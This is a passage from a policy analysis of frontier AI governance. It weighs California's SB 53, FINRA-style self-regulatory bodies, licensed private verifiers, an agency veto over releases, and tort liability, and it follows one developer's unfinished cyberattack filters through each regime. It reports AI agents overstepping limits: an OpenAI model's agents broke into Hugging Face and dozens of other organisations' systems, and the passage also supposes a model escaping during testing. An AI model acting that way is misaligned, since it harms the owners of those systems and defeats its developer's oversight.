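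Publication probably does more to discourage weak plans. Researchers and customers can compare frameworks, and a threshold far above everyone else's would attract attention. A company that later weakened its plan would have to explain why. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a company with a weak plan to make strong claims about safety.

Khan objects that under OpenAI's blueprint, which has similar publication rules, the developer would write both the framework and the report and decide what to redact. The annual audit would test whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete.

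Making the plans legally binding may make them vaguer. The attorney general could check a fixed figure, like the 1% of compute that Anthropic once promised to use for testing. A broken promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to prove, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

The successes in food and pollution are also less reassuring than they seem. The evidence that Coglianese and Crum cite on food comes partly from the federal rule for juice producers, which requires a plan but also a fixed result, a 100,000-fold reduction in the most relevant germ. Factories under the pollution laws could measure what they released each year. A developer that has avoided a catastrophe for a year may have had a good plan or just been lucky.

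A stricter version of the same approach could address some of these problems. Coglianese and Crum suggest that companies whose systems have already caused trouble might need a regulator to approve their plans. They would also allow fixed rules where both the danger and the remedy are well understood. Without such additions, SB 53 can make a company have a plan, tell the truth about it and follow it until the company changes it, but it cannot ensure that the plan is good.

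### The unfinished filters

The developer whose filters against cyberattacks need six more weeks would face greater legal risk in California than under the accord. If it released the model early, it would break the law by breaching its own framework, and the attorney general could sue. Its executives could declare the filters adequate, but they would need reasonable grounds, and the engineers' request for six more weeks would be evidence that they lacked them. The law would also protect a member of the safety team who reported the matter to the attorney general.

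Under SB 53, a company that opens its model only to a small group of vetted customers must still publish a transparency report, because the law treats this as a deployment unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model.

The executives could still amend the framework to allow release when a rival launches a comparable model, and publish their reasons within 30 days. The law does not clearly require the company to publish the new version before acting on it. If the framework already contained such a clause, like the one OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the executives might not need to amend it.

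If the rival is a large developer, it too would have to publish a framework and a transparency report. The executives would then learn something about the rival's safeguards, but perhaps only on the day of its launch, when they may already have made their decision.

In Europe, the AI Office would normally receive the company's report before the model went on sale and could ask why unfinished filters were acceptable. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor might examine the decision months after the release. California's officials might learn of the model's hacking abilities before launch from a quarterly summary or a whistleblower. Otherwise they would read about them on the company's website on launch day.

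## The case for private regulators under government supervision

California's law lets every developer choose its own danger thresholds, so a lenient company can comply as easily as a strict one. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would write common rules for all developers. SROs are private bodies supervised by the government, like FINRA, which regulates American brokerages. Supporters want rules that draw on the industry's expertise and have the force of law. American finance has worked this way since the 1930s.

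### How FINRA works

FINRA's predecessor was founded in 1939, a year after Congress allowed such associations to regulate trading outside the stock exchanges. The association became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, according to FINRA's *The “What to Expect” Webcast Series*. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA. They had 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026). Membership is compulsory, so a firm that dislikes a rule cannot resign and keep trading.

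The industry funds FINRA, partly through fees on trades and on firms' income. FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of about $1.62 billion for 2026. FINRA does not budget for income from fines (its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains the policy), so it has less reason to fine firms to raise money.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but most need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After a proposal appears in the Federal Register, the SEC generally has up to 240 days to approve or reject it, according to FINRA. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas, who proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026, considers both tracks much faster than legislation or lawsuits. Thomas proposes that the law require decisions on the AI SRO's full rules within months rather than years,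 and let the SRO update its tests immediately. Even so, a rule that took eight months to approve might take effect after the model that prompted it was obsolete.

FINRA can fine, suspend or bar brokers, or order them to repay customers. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also examines FINRA, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the SEC's oversight every three years (FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024)).

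The electricity industry's SRO, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes standards to keep the power grid running. Its supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, is weaker than the SEC. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem but cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules itself. Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers, so that it could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry failed to produce a good one.

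### Three designs for an AI version

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) in June 2026. The paper links to Thomas's April article. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal proposal for a standards body, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The plans from Thomas, Google and Hassabis all call for an industry-funded body under federal supervision, but they differ in how much they would require of developers.

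| | Thomas | Google's FARO | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, until a test of capability replaces that figure | Developers of frontier models, with the same figure as a possible starting point | Labs whose models reach thresholds on the body's own benchmarks |
| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated proportions | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
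| Last word | The supervising agency, subject to appeal in federal court | The supervising agency, which has a veto | Not specified beyond federal oversight |
| Testing before release | Compulsory, even for models that only the developer uses | The developer attests that it followed its own framework and applied appropriate standards | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, later a condition of release in the US |
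| Audits | Compulsory, by the SRO's staff | Annual checks of procedure at first; compulsory audits of safety itself possible later | Outside auditors help with testing; no separate audit duty |

FARO would have the least effect at first. Until it adopted common standards, auditors would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a lenient framework could still pass. The company could also correct failings before the auditors finalised their report, which would go to FARO confidentially.

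Hassabis's body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, to prevent them from training their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary". Thomas's design is more detailed on enforcement. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervising agency would handle large fines and the suspension of models already on the market.

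Some of the demand for such a body came from Washington's improvised interventions in the summer of 2026. The export controls on Anthropic's models forced the company to disable one of them, Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal talks. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator under the SEC, a plan Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC has long experience with SROs but little knowledge of biological weapons or hacking, so Thomas would instead build a supervisor from part of CAISI, the federal centre that already tests models.

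The White House plan then stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without government oversight, and hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face its first evaluations, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

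The three companies describe FINRA as their model, but their plan lacks compulsory membership and a supervising agency, the two features that give FINRA its power. Membership would be voluntary, as in the accord, so a company that disliked a finding could presumably leave. The new body might still help develop tests that a later law could make binding, and it would probably judge more consistently than each company would alone.

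### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government license several private regulators. Each company would have to choose one but could later switch. Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, and to invent better methods of inspection, some using AI.

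*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit their client companies every year. As an incentive to join, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. If a hacker used a model to rob a bank, the bank could not sue the developer. The developer would still be liable if the model escaped during testing and robbed the bank itself. A developer would lose its protection if it had been reckless or deceitful.

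Bills in two states use a similar exchange. California's SB 813 would create a commission to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), whose approval would give developers some protection from liability. The bill was still pending in April 2026. By May, Ohio legislators had introduced a related bill, under which a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would protect developers less than Ball's proposal, since victims could still sue and win.

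Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, wants elected governments to decide which outcomes matter, such as the acceptable level of biological risk. Licensed IVOs would then design and run the tests. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, argues that decisions about how much risk to accept are questions of value, which private companies have no right to settle for everyone else. This is a good objection to an SRO whose members write the standards, though the supervising agency could answer part of it by rejecting any standard that accepted too much risk.

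Thomas objects that competing regulators would make the government pay for the technical work twice, because a government that sets only the outcome cannot check a verifier's results without running its own tests. Ball replies that a single regulator would impose one approach on companies with different needs. That argument is strong for an industry with many kinds of product but weaker for frontier developers, because there may be only a dozen of them and several verifiers would each depend on a handful of clients.

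This dependence raises the main worry about the approach, which is that verifiers will attract clients by being lenient. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if a certifier negligently ignores a client's failings, the government could revoke its licence, and all its other clients would lose their legal protection too. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation.

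Revoking a licence would probably work best as a penalty for gross negligence by a small certifier. If most of the leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate to do it. In Ball's example, the revocation also comes after a model has caused major harm. Hadfield and Freedman would let the government withdraw an IVO's licence earlier, for instance when its methods have become obsolete. But officials would then need enough expertise to recognise obsolete methods, and private verifiers were meant to supply that expertise.

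### Why rivals need legal cover

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree among themselves to slow their race. If two companies agreed to hold back their new models for six weeks while both improved their filters, customers would see two rivals agreeing to withhold products, which is the kind of agreement that antitrust law exists to prevent. Sharing information about safety methods is less suspicious, but Ball thinks even that could get developers into trouble unless a third party handled the exchange.

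The antitrust risk became concrete on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the companies' leaders took part in an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

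FINRA's members can agree on standards of conduct with less antitrust risk because Congress put the SRO system into law. An AI statute could give developers similar protection. Until one passes, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. The companies' own standards authority would have neither protection. Hassabis's proposed power to coordinate a slowdown would carry especially high antitrust risk without a statute to authorize it.

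Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994 gives some support to their caution about an exemption. Dealers on the Nasdaq market had kept their profit margins wide by avoiding certain price quotes, even though they belonged to an SRO that was supposed to police them. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to exchange test results. It would protect them less if they agreed to a delay, because customers can sue whatever the regulators advise. A narrow exemption for rules approved by a public agency seems the best compromise, since the agency could reject a rule that served mainly to protect profits.

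### A dozen members instead of 3,000

If FINRA bars a brokerage firm, the firm's customers will find another. An AI SRO might have about a dozen members, several of them among the richest companies in the world, and suspending one leading model could disrupt a large part of the economy. The members would also meet often and might become lenient with each other.

Thomas replies that officials and the public can watch a dozen companies far more closely than thousands. Bernie Madoff could run an enormous investment fraud unnoticed among the many other brokers, but no frontier developer could go unnoticed that way. Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals. The first reply is only half convincing, because everyone already knows who the developers are, and having few members does not make it easier to find a dangerous ability inside a model. The second is more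 persuasive when a rule burdens some companies more than others, since no member has a reason to defend a rule that would hurt them all.

Thomas's design relies heavily on the board to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and the public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Even so, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report concerns in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* about "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win majority support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. This should produce governors whom companies respect, but it also lets the industry reject the people most likely to challenge it.

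The other way industry can capture a regulator is by funding it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They propose funding the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry and using developers' money only for shared testing tools. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. But Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models, so the levy would not fully separate the regulator from the companies it regulates.

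Capture might also produce rules that entrench the largest labs, which critics of the proposals fear, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Thomas answers that compliance costs little compared with the billions of dollars it takes to train a frontier model. This argument applies to start-ups that train their own frontier models, but it applies less well to open-source developers whose models others modify and distribute.

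FINRA has critics on both the left and the right. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2017) called it "largely unaccountable to the industry or to the public". Steele (2026), writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) recommends a public-interest majority on FARO's board and published summaries of audits. Publishing summaries would be easy to adopt and would let outsiders notice if FARO never found anything wrong.

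### How much power a private body may hold

The US Constitution limits the government's ability to hand its powers to private parties. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an SRO's rules cannot take effect without government approval, and some courts have suggested that the supervising agency must also be able to edit them. Enforcement raises the same problem, so Thomas would let the agency act against members directly and hear appeals from the SRO's decisions. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, has also written on the constitutional question, and his paper's abstract says that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Ball's scheme probably faces less constitutional difficulty, because no company has to join.

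These limits conflict with another reason for wanting an SRO, keeping politicians at a distance. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas sees an SRO's board, which the president cannot dismiss, as the best remaining protection against rules that change with every election. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, similarly prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. However, giving the supervising agency more power makes the SRO more likely to survive a legal challenge but also easier for a president to steer.

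Thomas would require the agency to give reasons for its edits, keep them within subjects listed in the law and defend them in court if challenged. These rules should stop crude interference, but an agency could still delay approvals or make clear that it wanted less enforcement. Such pressure may have affected FINRA, whose disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) connects the drop with the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, but the number had already been falling for a decade, under presidents of both parties.

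### When the rival has to wait too

Under Thomas's SRO, the developer whose filters against cyberattacks need six more weeks of work would not decide for itself whether they were good enough. The SRO would already have set a threshold for hacking ability, and any model above it would have to pass further tests before release. This model would probably fail because its filters still let harmful requests through. The executives could appeal, but that might well take longer than finishing the filters. If they released the model anyway, the SRO could impose penalties, and the supervising agency could suspend the model if the SRO did nothing.

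The rival would have to pass the same tests. If its safeguards were no better, it would have to wait too, and the developer would lose few customers by being careful. This is the biggest advantage of an SRO over the California law, which makes each company keep its own promises but doesn't make those promises equally strict. The advantage would be smaller if the rival were a foreign company that published its model's weights. Thomas would bar American businesses from deploying such a model until it had passed, but a determined hacker could still download it.

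The weaker designs would leave the decision closer to where it is now. In FARO's first years, the developer would have to attest that it had followed its own framework. It could not honestly do so with unfinished filters unless the framework allowed an exception when a rival launched. During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the reviewers could object to the release but not prevent it. Under Ball's scheme, the outcome would depend on which certifier the company had chosen. One certifier might require finished filters while another accepted the present ones. A company that satisfied the second could release the model immediately and be protected from lawsuits by the hackers' victims.

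## The case for a public agency that can stop a release

Under the private schemes, developers pay for their regulator or choose it. A public agency with a veto would take the final decision on a release away from developers and anyone they pay. Supporters point to harms that nobody can undo. A court can make a company compensate a robbed bank, but no payment would bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic. Supporters therefore argue that people who answer to the public should decide, before release, whether to run such a risk.

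*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is an early statement of the case. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that the abilities spread quickly. They wanted governments to oversee safety standards and require developers to register and report. They also discussed licences to release frontier models or even to train them.

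OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, as CSIS recalls, but the company's 2026 blueprint would not let officials block a release. Demand for a veto now comes mainly from legislators and advocacy groups, though Anthropic has also proposed one. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens, according to Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026).

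The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody can take back the copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes. A power to recall such a model would therefore prevent much of the harm, though it would not help if the model had already told someone how to make a weapon.

### From registration to recall

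An agency's tools differ mainly in who has to prove what. Registration requires the least, because nobody has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous, but officials still learn which developers to watch. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would appear in a public registry and tell the Commerce Department who owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The next step is government testing. A bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July would give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before the model went on the market. The fine for failing to comply would be at least $100,000 a day while the model remains available (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026)). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department in 2025, with fines of at least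 $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)). If a law requires only access, the government has to find the danger, and a model that passes a poor test can go on sale.

A safety case reverses this. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The developer begins with a broad claim, such as that releasing the model will not significantly help anyone attack a power grid. It then divides the claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, and the regulator looks for gaps. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish several kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could.

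Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. But a safety case can become a formality. A British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

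The burden of proof matters especially for AI because, as Khan points out, the methods for evaluating severe risks do not yet exist. The lack of methods helps the developer if the government has to prove danger, but keeps the model off the market if the developer has to prove safety.

A licence gives the safety case legal force, since the company may not proceed until the agency accepts the developer's evidence. The agency can use tests of the finished model to decide whether to license its release, but before training there is no model to test, so it has to judge the company's security and plans.

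An emergency order puts the burden of proof back on the government. Under the federal law proposed in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use, or recall it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Orders under the July FRONTIER Act would last longer, with provisional orders expiring after 45 days and final ones after 90, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

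ARI expects emergencies to be rare because the agency would set minimum standards for every developer's framework, including conditions for stopping. Government examiners would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. If examiners disputed a safeguard, the company should halt until the dispute was settled. That rule may do more than the emergency power, since a developer with doubtful safeguards would have to wait even if no one had proved that a disaster was imminent.

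### What California gave up after SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to adopting a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would not have needed prior approval, but the attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was hurt. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and created a Board of Frontier Models to help oversee the rules. The state would have updated the definition of a covered model every year (LegiPlex).

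In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the "trust but verify" report. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, kept the safety plans and whistleblower protections but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the audits, the board and the shutdown requirement. Of the dropped provisions, only the audit requirement has since reappeared, in Illinois.

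SB 53 also defines frontier models by computing power, so Newsom's stated objection does not fully explain why he signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047. The more important difference is probably that SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

### Congress before and after the midterms

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

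That day, while Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass a new bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Schatz was a co-sponsor. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
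- Frontier developers would have safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Roll Call mentions no power for the board to veto a release. The board could have enforced its standards, but its right to see a model for 45 days would not by itself have let it block the release. The bill was still stricter on incident reporting than Warner's July proposal. Reporting would have been voluntary under that proposal, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

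Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and the request failed. Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws. Cruz was working on his own catastrophic risk bill with senators from both parties. His complaint about authority leaves room for compromise. ARI's emergency orders, for example, would go before a judge within days.

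Democrats won the November midterms and will take control of Congress in January. In early December their legislators put forward three tougher proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
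|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Control over release | Commerce secretary can block a model | Developer needs approval before release | Government can block a dangerous model |
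| Main difference from the others | Can limit how fast capabilities grow | Full licensing | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Any bill that does not pass by 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it in either Congress.

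A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September goes further than all of these. It would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The ban would apply to a superintelligent model however strong its safety case was.

### Wrongful delay and small companies

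Holding back a safe model also does harm, because people go without its benefits. Officials may be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster they permitted but will rarely notice a benefit they delayed.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that holding a model for a month costs its developer and customers $600 million, and releasing an unsafe model would cause $1 billion of expected harm. If the delay would prevent all of that harm, officials should hold the model only when they think it at least 60% likely to be unsafe, because 0.6 × $1 billion = $600 million. If the expected harm were $10 billion, a 6% chance would be enough. A veto therefore makes sense for models near a catastrophic threshold, but much less sense for routine updates.

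A licence could also shut out companies that can't afford to prepare a safety case. To avoid this, ARI would cover only developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This would exempt nearly all start-ups. But ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure, since efficient developers may match today's best models with less. Warner's July bill instead covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety (Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026)). That definition would cover a small company's dangerous model, but the company might not know that the law applied until someone had tested the model.

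### Political misuse of a veto

A president could use a release veto to punish a company for its politics or to extract favours. The Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic shows that this risk is real, but it also exists without a licensing law. ARI writes that the administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). A licensing law could at least require published criteria, written reasons and court review.

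These protections help more against the abuse of emergency orders than of licences. An official has to issue an emergency order and defend it before a judge, but can abuse a licence by leaving the application unanswered while the company loses sales. A licence protects better against a catastrophe because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but that burden also makes it easier to misuse.

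A deadline for the agency's decision would help, but the rule must also say what happens if the agency misses it. OpenAI would let the developer release its model, which would put an untested product on the market because the agency failed to act. A better rule would let the developer go straight to a judge, who could order the agency to decide within days.

Courts offer less protection against favouritism. A company can challenge a refusal, but if officials approve a friendly company's dangerous model, there may be nobody with the right to sue before the harm occurs. Publishing the agency's test results and reasons would make such an approval more embarrassing but would not stop a determined president.

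### Models inside the lab and models from abroad

A veto over release comes too late if a model does harm while its developer is still using it internally, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face. ARI would therefore count internal use as deployment, and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. But developers try out new versions constantly, so a 45-day wait before each internal use would slow research far more than a wait before each product launch. Testing again only when a model nears a danger threshold would cause less delay.

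Companies also use models to build newer models, and progress could become too fast for the agency's reviews. ARI wants quarterly reports on how much research the models do, and notice of any major change within four business days. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act could go as far as banning fully automated AI research.

Foreign developers could escape an American agency's veto, much as they could escape an SRO's rules. How much this weakens the case for a veto depends on how far behind the foreign developers are. If they are six months behind, holding back an American model for six weeks gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same abilities. If they have already published an equivalent model, the delay gains very little. An agency would need to be able to consider foreign progress without treating every foreign release as a reason to approve an unsafe model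 at home.

### Forty-five days for the filters

The Warner and Schatz bill would leave the developer in the recurring example with little reason to hurry. The developer needs six more weeks, or 42 days, to finish its filters against cyberattacks, and the bill would require it to give the board access to the model 45 days before release. If it handed over the model today, the filters would be ready three days before the earliest launch date. But the board would have only those three days to test the finished filters, so the rules should probably restart part of the 45-day period after a major change.

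The rival would have gone through the same review, so the board would know how good the rival's safeguards were, something the developer's executives can now only guess at.

If the executives still wanted to launch with unfinished filters, whether the agency could stop them would depend on who had the burden of proof. Under a licence, the executives would have to show that the filters were adequate, and their own engineers' tests would count against them. Under ARI's emergency power, officials would have to persuade a judge that severe harm was imminent. The model's ability to break into well-protected software would be good evidence, but the executives could reply that the rival's model was already on sale and could do the same. ARI's ordinary rule would avoid that argument, because the company would have to wait while examiners disputed the filters. The rule would also apply to the copies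 that the company's staff were using in the meantime.

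## The case for liability, and harms too large to pay for

An agency with a veto must judge a model before it has hurt anyone, whereas liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers and fix them, even if no official ever examines its models.

Suppose an engineer thinks of a $10 million improvement to a model's filters that would prevent $50 million of expected damage from fraud. A company that had to pay for the damage would make the improvement, even if nobody in government knew the filters existed. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore wants tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, at the centre of AI policy. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler"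 until regulation arrived.

In theory, liability can lead companies to take exactly the right amount of caution. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out the conditions for this, which include rational companies, perfect information and courts that work properly. Under these conditions, companies would add precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. Trout also lists ways real industries fall short of these conditions, such as companies that cannot pay, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout.

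### What a victim has to prove

Suppose the developer in the recurring example releases its model with unfinished filters, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because the doctors cannot see her records. Her family could try three kinds of claim against the developer.

| Claim | What the family must prove, besides the death | How the developer might avoid paying |
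|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this failure caused the death | Show that its care was reasonable, or that nobody could have foreseen the crime |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the death | Persuade the court that building AI is not abnormally dangerous |
| Product liability | The model was defective, and the defect caused the death | Argue that the model is a service, or that no safer design was practical |

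American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under it, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. To apply the formula here, a court would have to decide how much six more weeks of work on the filters would have reduced the danger. A regulator would face much the same technical question.

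Strict liability avoids that question, because the developer pays even if it was careful. Courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite as examples, and argues that frontier AI belongs among them. The family would still have to trace the attack to this developer's model.

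Under product liability law, a defect can be a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or a missing warning. The law protects bystanders as well as customers, but American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

### When liability works better than regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

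Developers know more than officials about their own models and about which precautions are cheap, which is an argument for liability. But developers can be wrong, as OpenAI was about the abilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face. The prospect of paying large damages might have given the company more reason to check, though it would not have helped the company work out what to look for. Governments also know things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to build weapons.

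The largest developers could compensate a hacked hospital or the victims of a large fraud, but no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic.

Those who cause harm often escape lawsuits when the harm is hard to trace or appears years later. A criminal who writes malicious software with a model has no reason to reveal which model it was. Even when a developer's own agents do the damage, the victims may not know. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. California's attorney general can demand evidence by subpoena, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. This is the state's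 side of the dispute, but a private victim would start with weaker powers to obtain evidence.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts spend money only when someone sues, while an agency has to inspect even careful companies. The saving is large for driving, where an agency would have to monitor millions of people, but small for frontier AI, which has perhaps a dozen developers. A trial over why a model behaved as it did would also require expensive experts.

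Shavell's tests favour liability for frontier AI harms that are moderate and have a traceable cause, and regulation for catastrophic ones. Shavell expected that society would often need both.

### When the damage exceeds the company

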